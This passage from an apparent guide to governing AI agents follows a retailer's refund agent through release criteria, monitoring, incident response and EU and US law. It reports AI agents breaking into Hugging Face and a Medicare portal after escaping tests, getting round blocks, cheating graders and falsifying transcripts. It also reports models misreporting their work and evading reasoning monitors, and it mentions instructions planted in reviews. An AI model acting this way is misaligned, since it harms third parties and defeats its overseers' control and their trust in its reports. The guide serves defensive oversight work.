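OpenAI chose the stricter side of this trade-off after the September incident. It resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Deciding whether to release

The retailer should write down its release criteria before it sees any results. Otherwise, a team that finds three failures in 300 trials after months of work will easily think of reasons to discount two of them. Repeating the test until the agent passes is just as misleading. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten separate rounds. The criteria should therefore fix the number of rounds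 and require the team to report all of them.

For the refund agent, the criteria might be:

- no failures in 1,200 representative trials;
- no successful attempt to get past a cap, the login or the log's protection;
- a successful shutdown during a batch of payments;
- a catch rate of at least 80% for false requests planted in the approver's queue.

The retailer chooses the last criterion, and no framework supplies the figure. Failing any of the other three would be hard to excuse.

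The head of customer service, as the agent's owner, decides whether to release it, but the risk team should be able to block the release. The product team supplies the evidence and shouldn't have the deciding vote. The risk team may not use its power to refuse if doing so takes courage, so the retailer could require the team's written consent and treat silence as a refusal.

The retailer could also deploy the agent for only some refunds. Its 300 clean trials are too few to show that the agent would stay within the loss limit on 10,000 refunds a month. They are enough for 2,500, because even a 1% failure rate would then mean 25 bad refunds and a loss of 1,000 euros. Clerks would handle the other 7,500. If employees then checked 900 of the agent's live refunds and found no failures, the retailer would have 1,200 clean results and could lift the restriction. One employee doing 200 thorough checks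 a month would need four and a half months.

According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI would provide a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals on cybersecurity only to a smaller group that it had approved separately.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Unlike a list of passed tests, it includes the reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have used safety cases for decades. Anthropic's "strong argument" about catastrophic misuse, which replaced its fixed controls for each capability threshold, has much in common with a safety case.

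The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A useful addition is to state what would make each claim false:

| Claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds cost at most 1,000 euros a month | 300 clean trials; a limit of 2,500 refunds a month | Real e-mails differ from the test e-mails |
| A faulty agent can't pay out more than 20,000 euros in a day | Direct attempts to exceed the cap | The agent can reach the bank by another route |
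| A stranger can't redirect a customer's refunds | Attempts without a login and with an expired pass; false requests planted for the approver | A thief has the customer's password and the approver is careless |
| The retailer can stop the agent and reconstruct what it did | A shutdown drill; a deliberately altered log entry that the hash check detected | Nobody is on duty at night |

Laying out the argument this way makes it easier to challenge. A reviewer might notice that the third claim depends on a tired employee and ask for the delay on first payments to a new account.

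To find missing claims, ASD's ACSC recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for harm caused by the interaction of people, software and equipment rather than by one broken part. For instance, the refund agent and the warehouse scanner could each work correctly, but the agent could still reject an honest refund request because the returned parcel sat unscanned over a weekend.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to release the system. They look for evidence that supports release, and a long, orderly document can make a weak argument look convincing. The retailer can give somebody from the risk team a few days to write the case against release, though an outside auditor might do it better. A safety case, like a risk rating, goes out of date when the agent's model, tools or suppliers change.

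### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but abandoned the launch in late September. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and completed more demanding tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it did worse on alignment tests in two areas, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

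The model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also sometimes continued a task without asking permission and tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up lazily at an obstacle. A deployer faces the same trade-off, because a new version that completes more refunds may do so partly by asking fewer questions.

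The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes let a safety test stop a commercial launch. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to have no new model. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI treated the decision as separate from its pause in training that month. But the company ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself, so outsiders can't easily tell how close the decision was.

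OpenAI hoped to reuse the model's base for later GPT-6 models. On 26 October it published a system card for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, less than two months after the cancelled launch.

In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether the new model fixed the problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that resemble agents' work. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

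OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra although it was still worse than GPT-6 Astra in one kind of honesty, a fault related to one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. That can be reasonable if the fault is smaller or if better monitoring compensates for it, and OpenAI did expand its monitoring. Mowshowitz is less reassured and argues that similar scores mean lost ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve. A retailer that switches its refund agent to GPT-6.2 Astra should at least check the agent's reports against the payment log, since OpenAI's own tests found the model weaker in this kind of honesty.

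## Monitoring, changes and incident response

The refund agent goes live with 2,500 refunds a month because 300 clean trials are too few to justify the full 10,000. From then on, any mistake the tests missed affects a real customer. The damage depends on how soon somebody notices and how much the agent can do in the meantime.

### Starting with a small rollout

IMDA suggests limiting a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. GovTech applied all three limits when it introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own developers could use them, and only on systems that gave little access to data and weren't critical infrastructure. The agents couldn't connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol.

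During this phase, GovTech built central logging and tried out a way for developers to reach approved tool servers from an isolated environment. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA described it, extends the agents to developers in other government agencies and then to outside contractors. GovTech is adding tool servers gradually, starting with the one for Figma, a design program.

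During the first phase, network settings caused problems, and developers had to approve so many requests that GovTech let agents run some commands in a sandbox without approval. The phase couldn't show much about outside tools or contractors because GovTech had excluded both. IMDA doesn't report how many incidents occurred.

The retailer would have the same difficulty if it started with its easiest refunds, such as one-item orders from long-standing customers. A month without problems would be little evidence of how well it would handle a Christmas order with five items and two partial returns. A random selection of refunds gives better evidence but exposes the retailer to difficult cases sooner. It can probably accept that risk because only a quarter of the refunds are at stake.

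### What to log

IMDA advises organisations to decide what their logs are for, such as stopping an agent in time or finding a fault afterwards, and to give priority to risky actions such as payments. For one refund, the retailer might keep these entries:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Mrs Silva's e-mail, received at 10:02 | Who asked, and in what words |
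| Tool call | Warehouse lookup for her order at 10:03 | Whether the agent checked before it paid |
| Permissions | Refunds up to 150 euros; agent version 2.3 | What the agent could do at that moment |
| Approval | None required, or the employee's name, decision and the facts she saw | Whether a person could have caught the mistake |
| Result | Refund of 85 euros accepted; transfer due the next day | Whether the money has left |

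Every log entry for a given refund needs the same reference number, so that an investigator can trace the refund across several systems. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing activity across software, is one way to link the entries. The log should also include refused requests, because repeated refusals can be the first sign that an agent is trying to get around a limit.

### Fixed rules, anomaly detection and a second model

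A fixed rule raises an alert when the agent does something the retailer has specified in advance, such as requesting a forbidden tool. The rule takes few resources to run, and anyone can see why it raised the alert. But a fraudster who discovers an hourly limit of 30 refunds can avoid an alert by stopping at 29.

A single hourly limit also works better at some times of day than others. The retailer's 333 refunds a day average 14 an hour over 24 hours, but 28 an hour if they all arrive within twelve. At that higher rate, ordinary variation would push the hourly total above 30 in about three hours out of ten, causing three or four false alerts a day.

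Anomaly detection compares the agent's behaviour with what is normal for that hour, product or customer. Thirty refunds in an hour would stand out at 3 a.m. but not in mid-afternoon. It can find frauds that nobody thought of, but it can also flag unusual activity caused by a postal strike or a product recall. ASD's ACSC warns that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour can miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity.

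A second model can check things that numbers don't capture, such as the wording of replies. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the company's current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack.

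The retailer can use all three methods for different events. It should also decide on the response in advance, so that nobody has to work it out at night:

| Event | Method | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests a forbidden tool or record three times in an hour | Fixed rule | Pause the agent until a person has looked |
| Refunds reach 30 an hour at night | Anomaly detection | Suspend payments and call the duty manager |
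| Refunds for one shoe triple in a week | Anomaly detection | Product team investigates the next morning |
| Reply promises something outside the policy | Second model | A clerk corrects it the same day |
| A refund goes through without a matching return | Fixed rule | Shut the agent down; clerks take over |

### The limits of logs

Logs can be too long for anyone to read. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. The team had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the team used about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI.

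The refund agent produces much less, perhaps 50,000 steps a month if each refund takes five. An employee still can't read them all, so the retailer has to choose which ones to review.

Deleting logs early protects privacy, but it can also destroy evidence of incidents that are discovered later. OpenAI discovered its agent's June intrusion into an Australian government website only in August, during a review of old test runs. If it had deleted its records after 30 days, it might never have found out. The retailer could delete the text of customers' e-mails after a few months and keep records of tool calls and payments for longer, since these usually contain less personal information.

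Agents' transcripts can also be misleading. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different logs, and METR didn't check OpenAI's report. Either way, the payment system's record is safer evidence of a refund than the agent's transcript.

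Written reasoning was more useful in this case because the agents explicitly described their attempts to deceive the automated graders. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that other models may reveal less, so innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Changes that need a new review

Many problems start with a change that somebody made on purpose. At least five kinds of change should prompt the retailer to review the agent again:

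| Change | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | The new model asks fewer questions and pays doubtful claims |
| Prompt | "Be generous with loyal customers" | The agent ignores the 30-day return period |
| Tool | The agent can issue store credit | The spending caps don't cover credit |
| Data source | The agent can search customer reviews | Strangers can plant instructions in a review |
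| Permissions | The cap rises from 150 to 200 euros | Each successful fraud can cost a third more |

IMDA recommends matching the depth of a review to the risk of the change. Small changes to a prompt might get a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy might require a full one. A change that affects high-stakes decisions might require a new risk assessment immediately. IMDA also recommends reviewing an agent when its performance drops, or when business conditions or legal requirements change.

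Reviewing prompt changes lightly is risky if people judge a change by its length. The five words in the table could cost the retailer more than a new model would. The retailer should fully review any edit that concerns money or a customer's identity, however short. It can deploy an urgent security fix first and review it a day or two later.

The retailer can't rely on monitoring to catch a bad change quickly. Suppose a new model doubles the agent's error rate from 0.5% to 1%. An employee who thoroughly checks 200 random refunds a month would find about two errors instead of one, a difference she couldn't distinguish from chance. The earlier clean trials don't help, because they tested the old model. The retailer should repeat its tests before the switch, give the new version a small share of refunds at first, and keep the old version available if the supplier allows it.

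### What eight hours of a hijacked agent cost

Suppose an attacker hijacks the refund agent at 11 p.m. and nobody notices until 7 a.m. If the payment system had no limits, the loss would be the rate of payment multiplied by the average refund and the time until somebody stopped the agent:

10 refunds a minute × 480 minutes × 40 euros = 192,000 euros

A cap of 30 refunds an hour would limit the agent to 240 refunds, or 9,600 euros, in eight hours. On a busy afternoon, the cap would delay some legitimate refunds until the evening, a minor inconvenience for customers.

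A sensible attacker would claim more than 40 euros, though. Claims of 150 euros, the most the agent can pay without approval, would raise the loss under the hourly cap to 36,000 euros. The daily cap would limit this to 20,000 euros, but only if it covers any rolling 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, an attack that began at 11 p.m. could use two days' allowance.

A quick response reduces the loss further. If somebody responds to an alert by suspending payments within half an hour, the hourly cap limits the loss to 30 refunds, or 1,200 euros at the average amount. The existing 24-hour hold might prevent the loss entirely if somebody identifies the false refunds before the hold ends.

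### Responding in order

When the duty manager discovers the hijacking, the retailer should work through these steps:

1. Stop the agent, starting with its payments.
2. Revoke its credentials, along with those of its sub-agents and any accounts it has created.
3. Preserve the logs, the e-mails it read and its memory before anyone repairs or restarts anything.
4. Establish the scope: which refunds, customers and systems the attack affected, including before the first alert.
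5. Reverse what is reversible, for example by cancelling refunds still on hold.
6. Notify affected customers, suppliers and authorities, within any legal deadline.
7. Find the causes, including why the controls failed and why nobody noticed sooner.
8. Rate the agent's actions again, then return it to work with a small share of refunds.

The steps can overlap. Customers may need a warning before the retailer knows the full scope, and a search for the cause may uncover more victims. But repairs shouldn't begin until someone has preserved the evidence.

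People often hesitate over the first step because the alert may be false. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The retailer could pause payments immediately, since an hour's pause delays only about 14 refunds on an average day.

A shutdown can leave work half done. Suppose the agent sends a refund to the payment system but stops before marking the order as refunded. A clerk who takes over sees no refund on the order and pays the customer again. The agent may also have promised a refund it never started. To prevent double payment, the payment system should give each refund a unique number and refuse a second request with that number. After any shutdown, somebody should compare payments, orders and replies from the last few hours.

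Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has set up. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages.

### Hugging Face, May to July 2026

OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence, with dates in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observes message-board activity and unauthorised internet access by agents |
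| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service fails; responders find that agents have gained administrator control of it, take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
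| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Another alert; responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
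| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down a remaining copy from the same model family |

OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly one every 12 seconds.

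OpenAI failed to establish the scope of the incident in early July. It stopped the compromised service, revoked credentials and preserved evidence, much as a response plan would require. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise that agents were using a message board or how important it was, although the responders to the June alert had found it. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests within two days, but agents found another way out by the next day.

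OpenAI also restarted the tests before it had found an important cause of the cheating. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Agents with apparently impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat, and closing one route did not remove their reason to look for another.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. However, an alert about hacking is harder to interpret during a test of hacking skills than when an agent is handling refunds. The account of the response comes only from OpenAI, because METR's investigation didn't cover it.

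### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

During another internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, later had its e-mails and text messages about the incident tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the events, in Australian eastern time:

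| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains unauthorised access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff see the e-mail in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, rate the impact as low and take the portal offline |
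| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the incident |

OpenAI notified the agency too late. Detection had already taken nearly eight weeks, and the company then waited another four. The portal stayed online with its flaw until 15 September, so someone with worse intentions could have exploited it in the meantime. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

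The extra weeks didn't prevent a mistake in this case, although a premature notice can cause alarm or contain mistakes. OpenAI's e-mail reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. Its later public statement listed credentials among the material the agent had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports.

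The agency also lost time because the e-mail sat in a public inbox for about 36 hours, and the low rating may have delayed it in reaching senior officials. The rating was defensible, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But a low-impact intrusion by a new kind of attacker can still need attention from senior officials.

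A rule that flagged repeated refusals might have alerted somebody earlier, in June. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the portal's blocks had told the agent "no" before it got round them.

The retailer should keep named contacts at its bank, its model supplier and the relevant authorities, and check every few months that they still answer. After the overnight hijacking, it could write to affected customers the same morning, even if it can only tell them which refunds it has stopped, what it is still checking and when it will write again.

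## Legal duties, outside audits and evidence of results

After the overnight hijacking, a customer, a regulator or a court may ask what the retailer was required to do and whether it did so. The frameworks it followed are voluntary, and most of the new laws apply to the companies that develop the largest models. A deployer's heaviest duties in the EU don't start until December 2027.

### What binds developers and deployers in December 2026

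The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It calls the developer of a model or system its "provider".

| Law | Developers | Deployers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Must not supply banned systems | Must not use AI for banned purposes | In force; newest bans since 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; more for the riskiest models | No direct duties | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
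| EU AI Act, transparency | Design the system to identify itself as AI; mark its output | Disclose deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Safety, documentation and quality requirements | Oversight, logs, incident reports | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | No direct duties | In force since January 2026 |
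| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | No direct duties | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audits of safety practices | No direct duties | Signed in July 2026 |

The EU AI Act's newest bans treat providers and deployers differently. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Forbidding the images in the terms of use would probably not be enough. A deployer breaks the law only by using the system to make the material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence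 pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the potential to cause large-scale harm, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Signatories must, for example, assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The retailer has similarly divided its own work among its board, the agent's owner and the risk team.

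Reed and colleagues explain that deployers of high-risk systems will have five main duties under Article 26 of the Act. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure the quality of the data they put in, monitor the system and keep its logs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Most are duties of care, so a deployer must have a working monitoring system but doesn't guarantee that nobody will come to harm. Only the duty to suspend is absolute. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

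These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect a further delay, because legislators chose fixed dates that don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

The postponement gives companies a reason to launch high-risk systems early and then avoid redesigning them, even to make them safer, because a system already in use before the relevant date stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for agents, because their models and tools change often.

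Some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The refund agent under EU law

The AI Act doesn't mention agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* argues that the Act still covers them, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system once it has an interface. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

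Even when the Act covers a system, most of its requirements apply only if the system is high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents aren't necessarily in that class. Paying refunds isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but assessing creditworthiness is, and the retailer's agent would be doing that if it decided whether a customer could afford to buy boots in instalments. The register entry that forbids the agent to grant credit therefore also helps keep it out of the high-risk class.

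The credit decision would stay on the high-risk list even if an employee approved it. According to Legal 500, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a reason to exempt them. The final guidelines are still pending.

The retailer also has to know its legal role. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains that the law may treat a company that builds an agent and runs it under its own brand as the agent's provider, and that the model supplier's compliance doesn't cover that agent. The retailer built its agent around a rented model, so it should assume that it is both provider and deployer. Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) says that providers must design their agents to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, which the retailer could do with one sentence in each e-mail. The duty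 to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content also covers text, so the retailer should ask its supplier whether the model's output already carries them.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly even where it applies, because lawmakers assumed that a system has clear limits when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's responsibility is easy to separate from the others'. The Act also uses accuracy, consistency and robustness as stand-ins for good performance. An agent that pays the right amount 99.5% of the time would score well on accuracy even if it also read forty other customers' orders. The Act contains relatively little on misuse, while the code of practice requires extensive precautions from the developers of the riskiest models. A retailer therefore benefits from precautions its supplier must take but has no similar duties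 itself.

For now, older laws probably matter more to the refund agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several that can apply at the same time, including data protection, cybersecurity and product liability law. The EU's data protection regulation makes the company in charge of personal data responsible for results and requires it to prove compliance. Reed and colleagues conclude that such a company can't blame its agent, because deciding to use an agent is a decision about how to process the data. Several European regulators took this position against Clearview AI, which had automatically collected more than three billion images of faces.

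In practice the obligation is less strict than it sounds. Reed and colleagues describe the standard as something like due diligence, because no governance system can prevent every failure and regulators are often more lenient with companies that followed official guidance. If one e-mail containing Mrs Silva's address went to the wrong person, the regulator would probably want to see the retailer's controls before considering a fine.

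### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The evaluation unit in its AI Office has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

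The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. It has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The retailer could try the reporting channel if its model supplier withheld information the retailer was entitled to.

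Incident reporting has started badly, and the Commission can't yet rely on the reports it receives. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Uuk reports that in November the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

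Lawyers also disagree about whether the office's powers cover models still in testing, as OpenAI's were when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Commission maintains that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on this, because the Act is product law centred on the moment a company puts something on the market. A more practical problem, according to Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, is that after an incident a provider can say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

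An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, calls for the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. With 36 evaluators, the EU could check only a few such claims thoroughly.

### American states and the federal government

Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, with a law on the most advanced AI models when its governor signed SB 315, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The three laws cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and aim to prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that Illinois goes further than the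 other two states by requiring an annual independent audit of a developer's safety practices.

California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and New York's law will give them 72 hours. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach roughly four weeks after documenting it, a delay that would miss either deadline.

None of these laws specifies how a retailer must run a refund agent. Colorado's 2024 law came closest to regulating deployers broadly, but the state replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC objects that the replacement drops many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A shorter California law, AB 316, may affect deployers more. Since January 2026, a company sued over harm from an AI system it developed,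 modified or used can't defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously, though it can still argue that it took reasonable care.

The federal government has spent a year trying to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), none of which is a statute. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would not change rules for deployers, and one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive as well. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own jurisdictions.

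According to Liu and colleagues, the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing model risk (SR 11-7 and SR 26-2) doesn't cover generative and agentic AI. An American bank that uses an agent to handle disputed payments still has to obey consumer and data protection law, but it won't find instructions for validating the agent in that guidance.

In the White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia voluntarily pledged to hire outside auditors, set up internal teams to monitor capabilities, and have a board committee oversee the reports. A company that ignored the pledge would risk embarrassment but not a fine. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* still described the accord as nonbinding after the November elections.

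The FTC has legal powers that the accord lacks. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation isn't a finding that any of them broke the law, and it creates no new duties for deployers.

States can also use consumer law, even where it doesn't mention AI. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October. The suits allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. A retailer that advertised its refund agent as "100% secure" would risk the same kind of claim.

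### How voluntary frameworks gain force

A voluntary framework becomes binding on a company that promises in a contract to follow it. If a shopping platform requires sellers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a retailer that loses its certificate can no longer sell there. Public bodies can set the same condition in their purchasing rules. EU law will require suppliers of models, tools and components for high-risk systems to have written agreements with the system's provider, and a breach of the rules on this can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover.

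Insurance can influence how companies control their agents through the price and conditions of cover. An insurer might offer the retailer a lower premium if it caps daily refunds. If the retailer then raised the cap without telling the insurer, it could lose its cover for a hijacking. Insurers need to know which controls reduce losses to price such a policy well, but agents haven't been in use long enough to produce much claims data.

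Regulators give weight to frameworks when deciding whom to punish. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, takes into account whether a company reported itself and can demonstrate good accountability arrangements. In Texas, a statute in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

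In court, frameworks can influence the standard of care, meaning the precautions that a reasonable company would have taken. Suppose Mrs Silva sues because a hidden instruction redirected her refund. The retailer would struggle to claim that the attack was unforeseeable, because goal hijacking is on OWASP's list. Following a recognised framework is evidence of care, though a judge may still find the precautions inadequate. The retailer's own documents can also hurt its case. If it promised in its policy to hold a review every six months but skipped the last two, it is worse off than if it had made no promise.

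The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, adds a stricter kind of liability for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori questions whether that argument should be enough for an AI developer, or whether a court should look at what the developer did to prevent the escape. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so Mrs Silva would need a different law to recover her 85 euros.

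### What a certificate, a product scheme and an audit examine

An outside examiner can assess the company, the product or a particular risk. Each assessment provides different evidence, but vendors tend to present them all in sales brochures as proof of "trustworthy AI".

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The company's management system | An AI agent and the controls around it | Whatever the contract or law specifies |
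| Typical evidence | Policies, interviews, samples of records | Documents and technical tests | Records, tests on the live system or a copy |
| Question for the retailer | Does someone own each risk and review it? | Does the refund agent have the listed controls, and did it pass the tests? | Can a stranger get Mrs Silva's data? |
| Unproved | That any particular agent is safe | That it resists attacks outside the tests | Anything outside the scope, or after the date |

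An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor usually checks samples of records. Suppose employees skipped the required approval for 48 of the retailer's 2,400 changes of bank details in a year, or 2%. A random sample of 25 changes would have a 60% chance of containing none of the 48. In that case, the retailer would keep its certificate even if the auditor did everything correctly.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, deals more directly with the product. One of its controls is to prevent leaks of personal information. The standard was created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for agents. A company that insures what it certifies has a reason to be careful, because it may share in the loss, but it also has a reason to certify many customers.

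An independent audit can examine one risk in more depth. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) counts at least 74 published lists of AI risks and criticizes almost all of them for not explaining how to turn a risk into a test with a result. It works through one example, the leak of an e-mail address that someone has entered in a conversation with a model.

The model in the example, a version of GPT-4 from 2023, never revealed the address when a tester simply asked for it. It did so in 51% of trials when the tester first showed it one example of a model giving out an address, and in 84% after three examples. The average is 45%, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the model on its worst result, which earns it an E, the lowest grade. That is sensible, because an attacker will use whichever method works. They also apply stricter limits to personal data that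 a model memorised in training, because the people concerned don't know that the model has their data. A 30% leak rate is enough for the worst severity score for memorised data, compared with 60% for data from the conversation.

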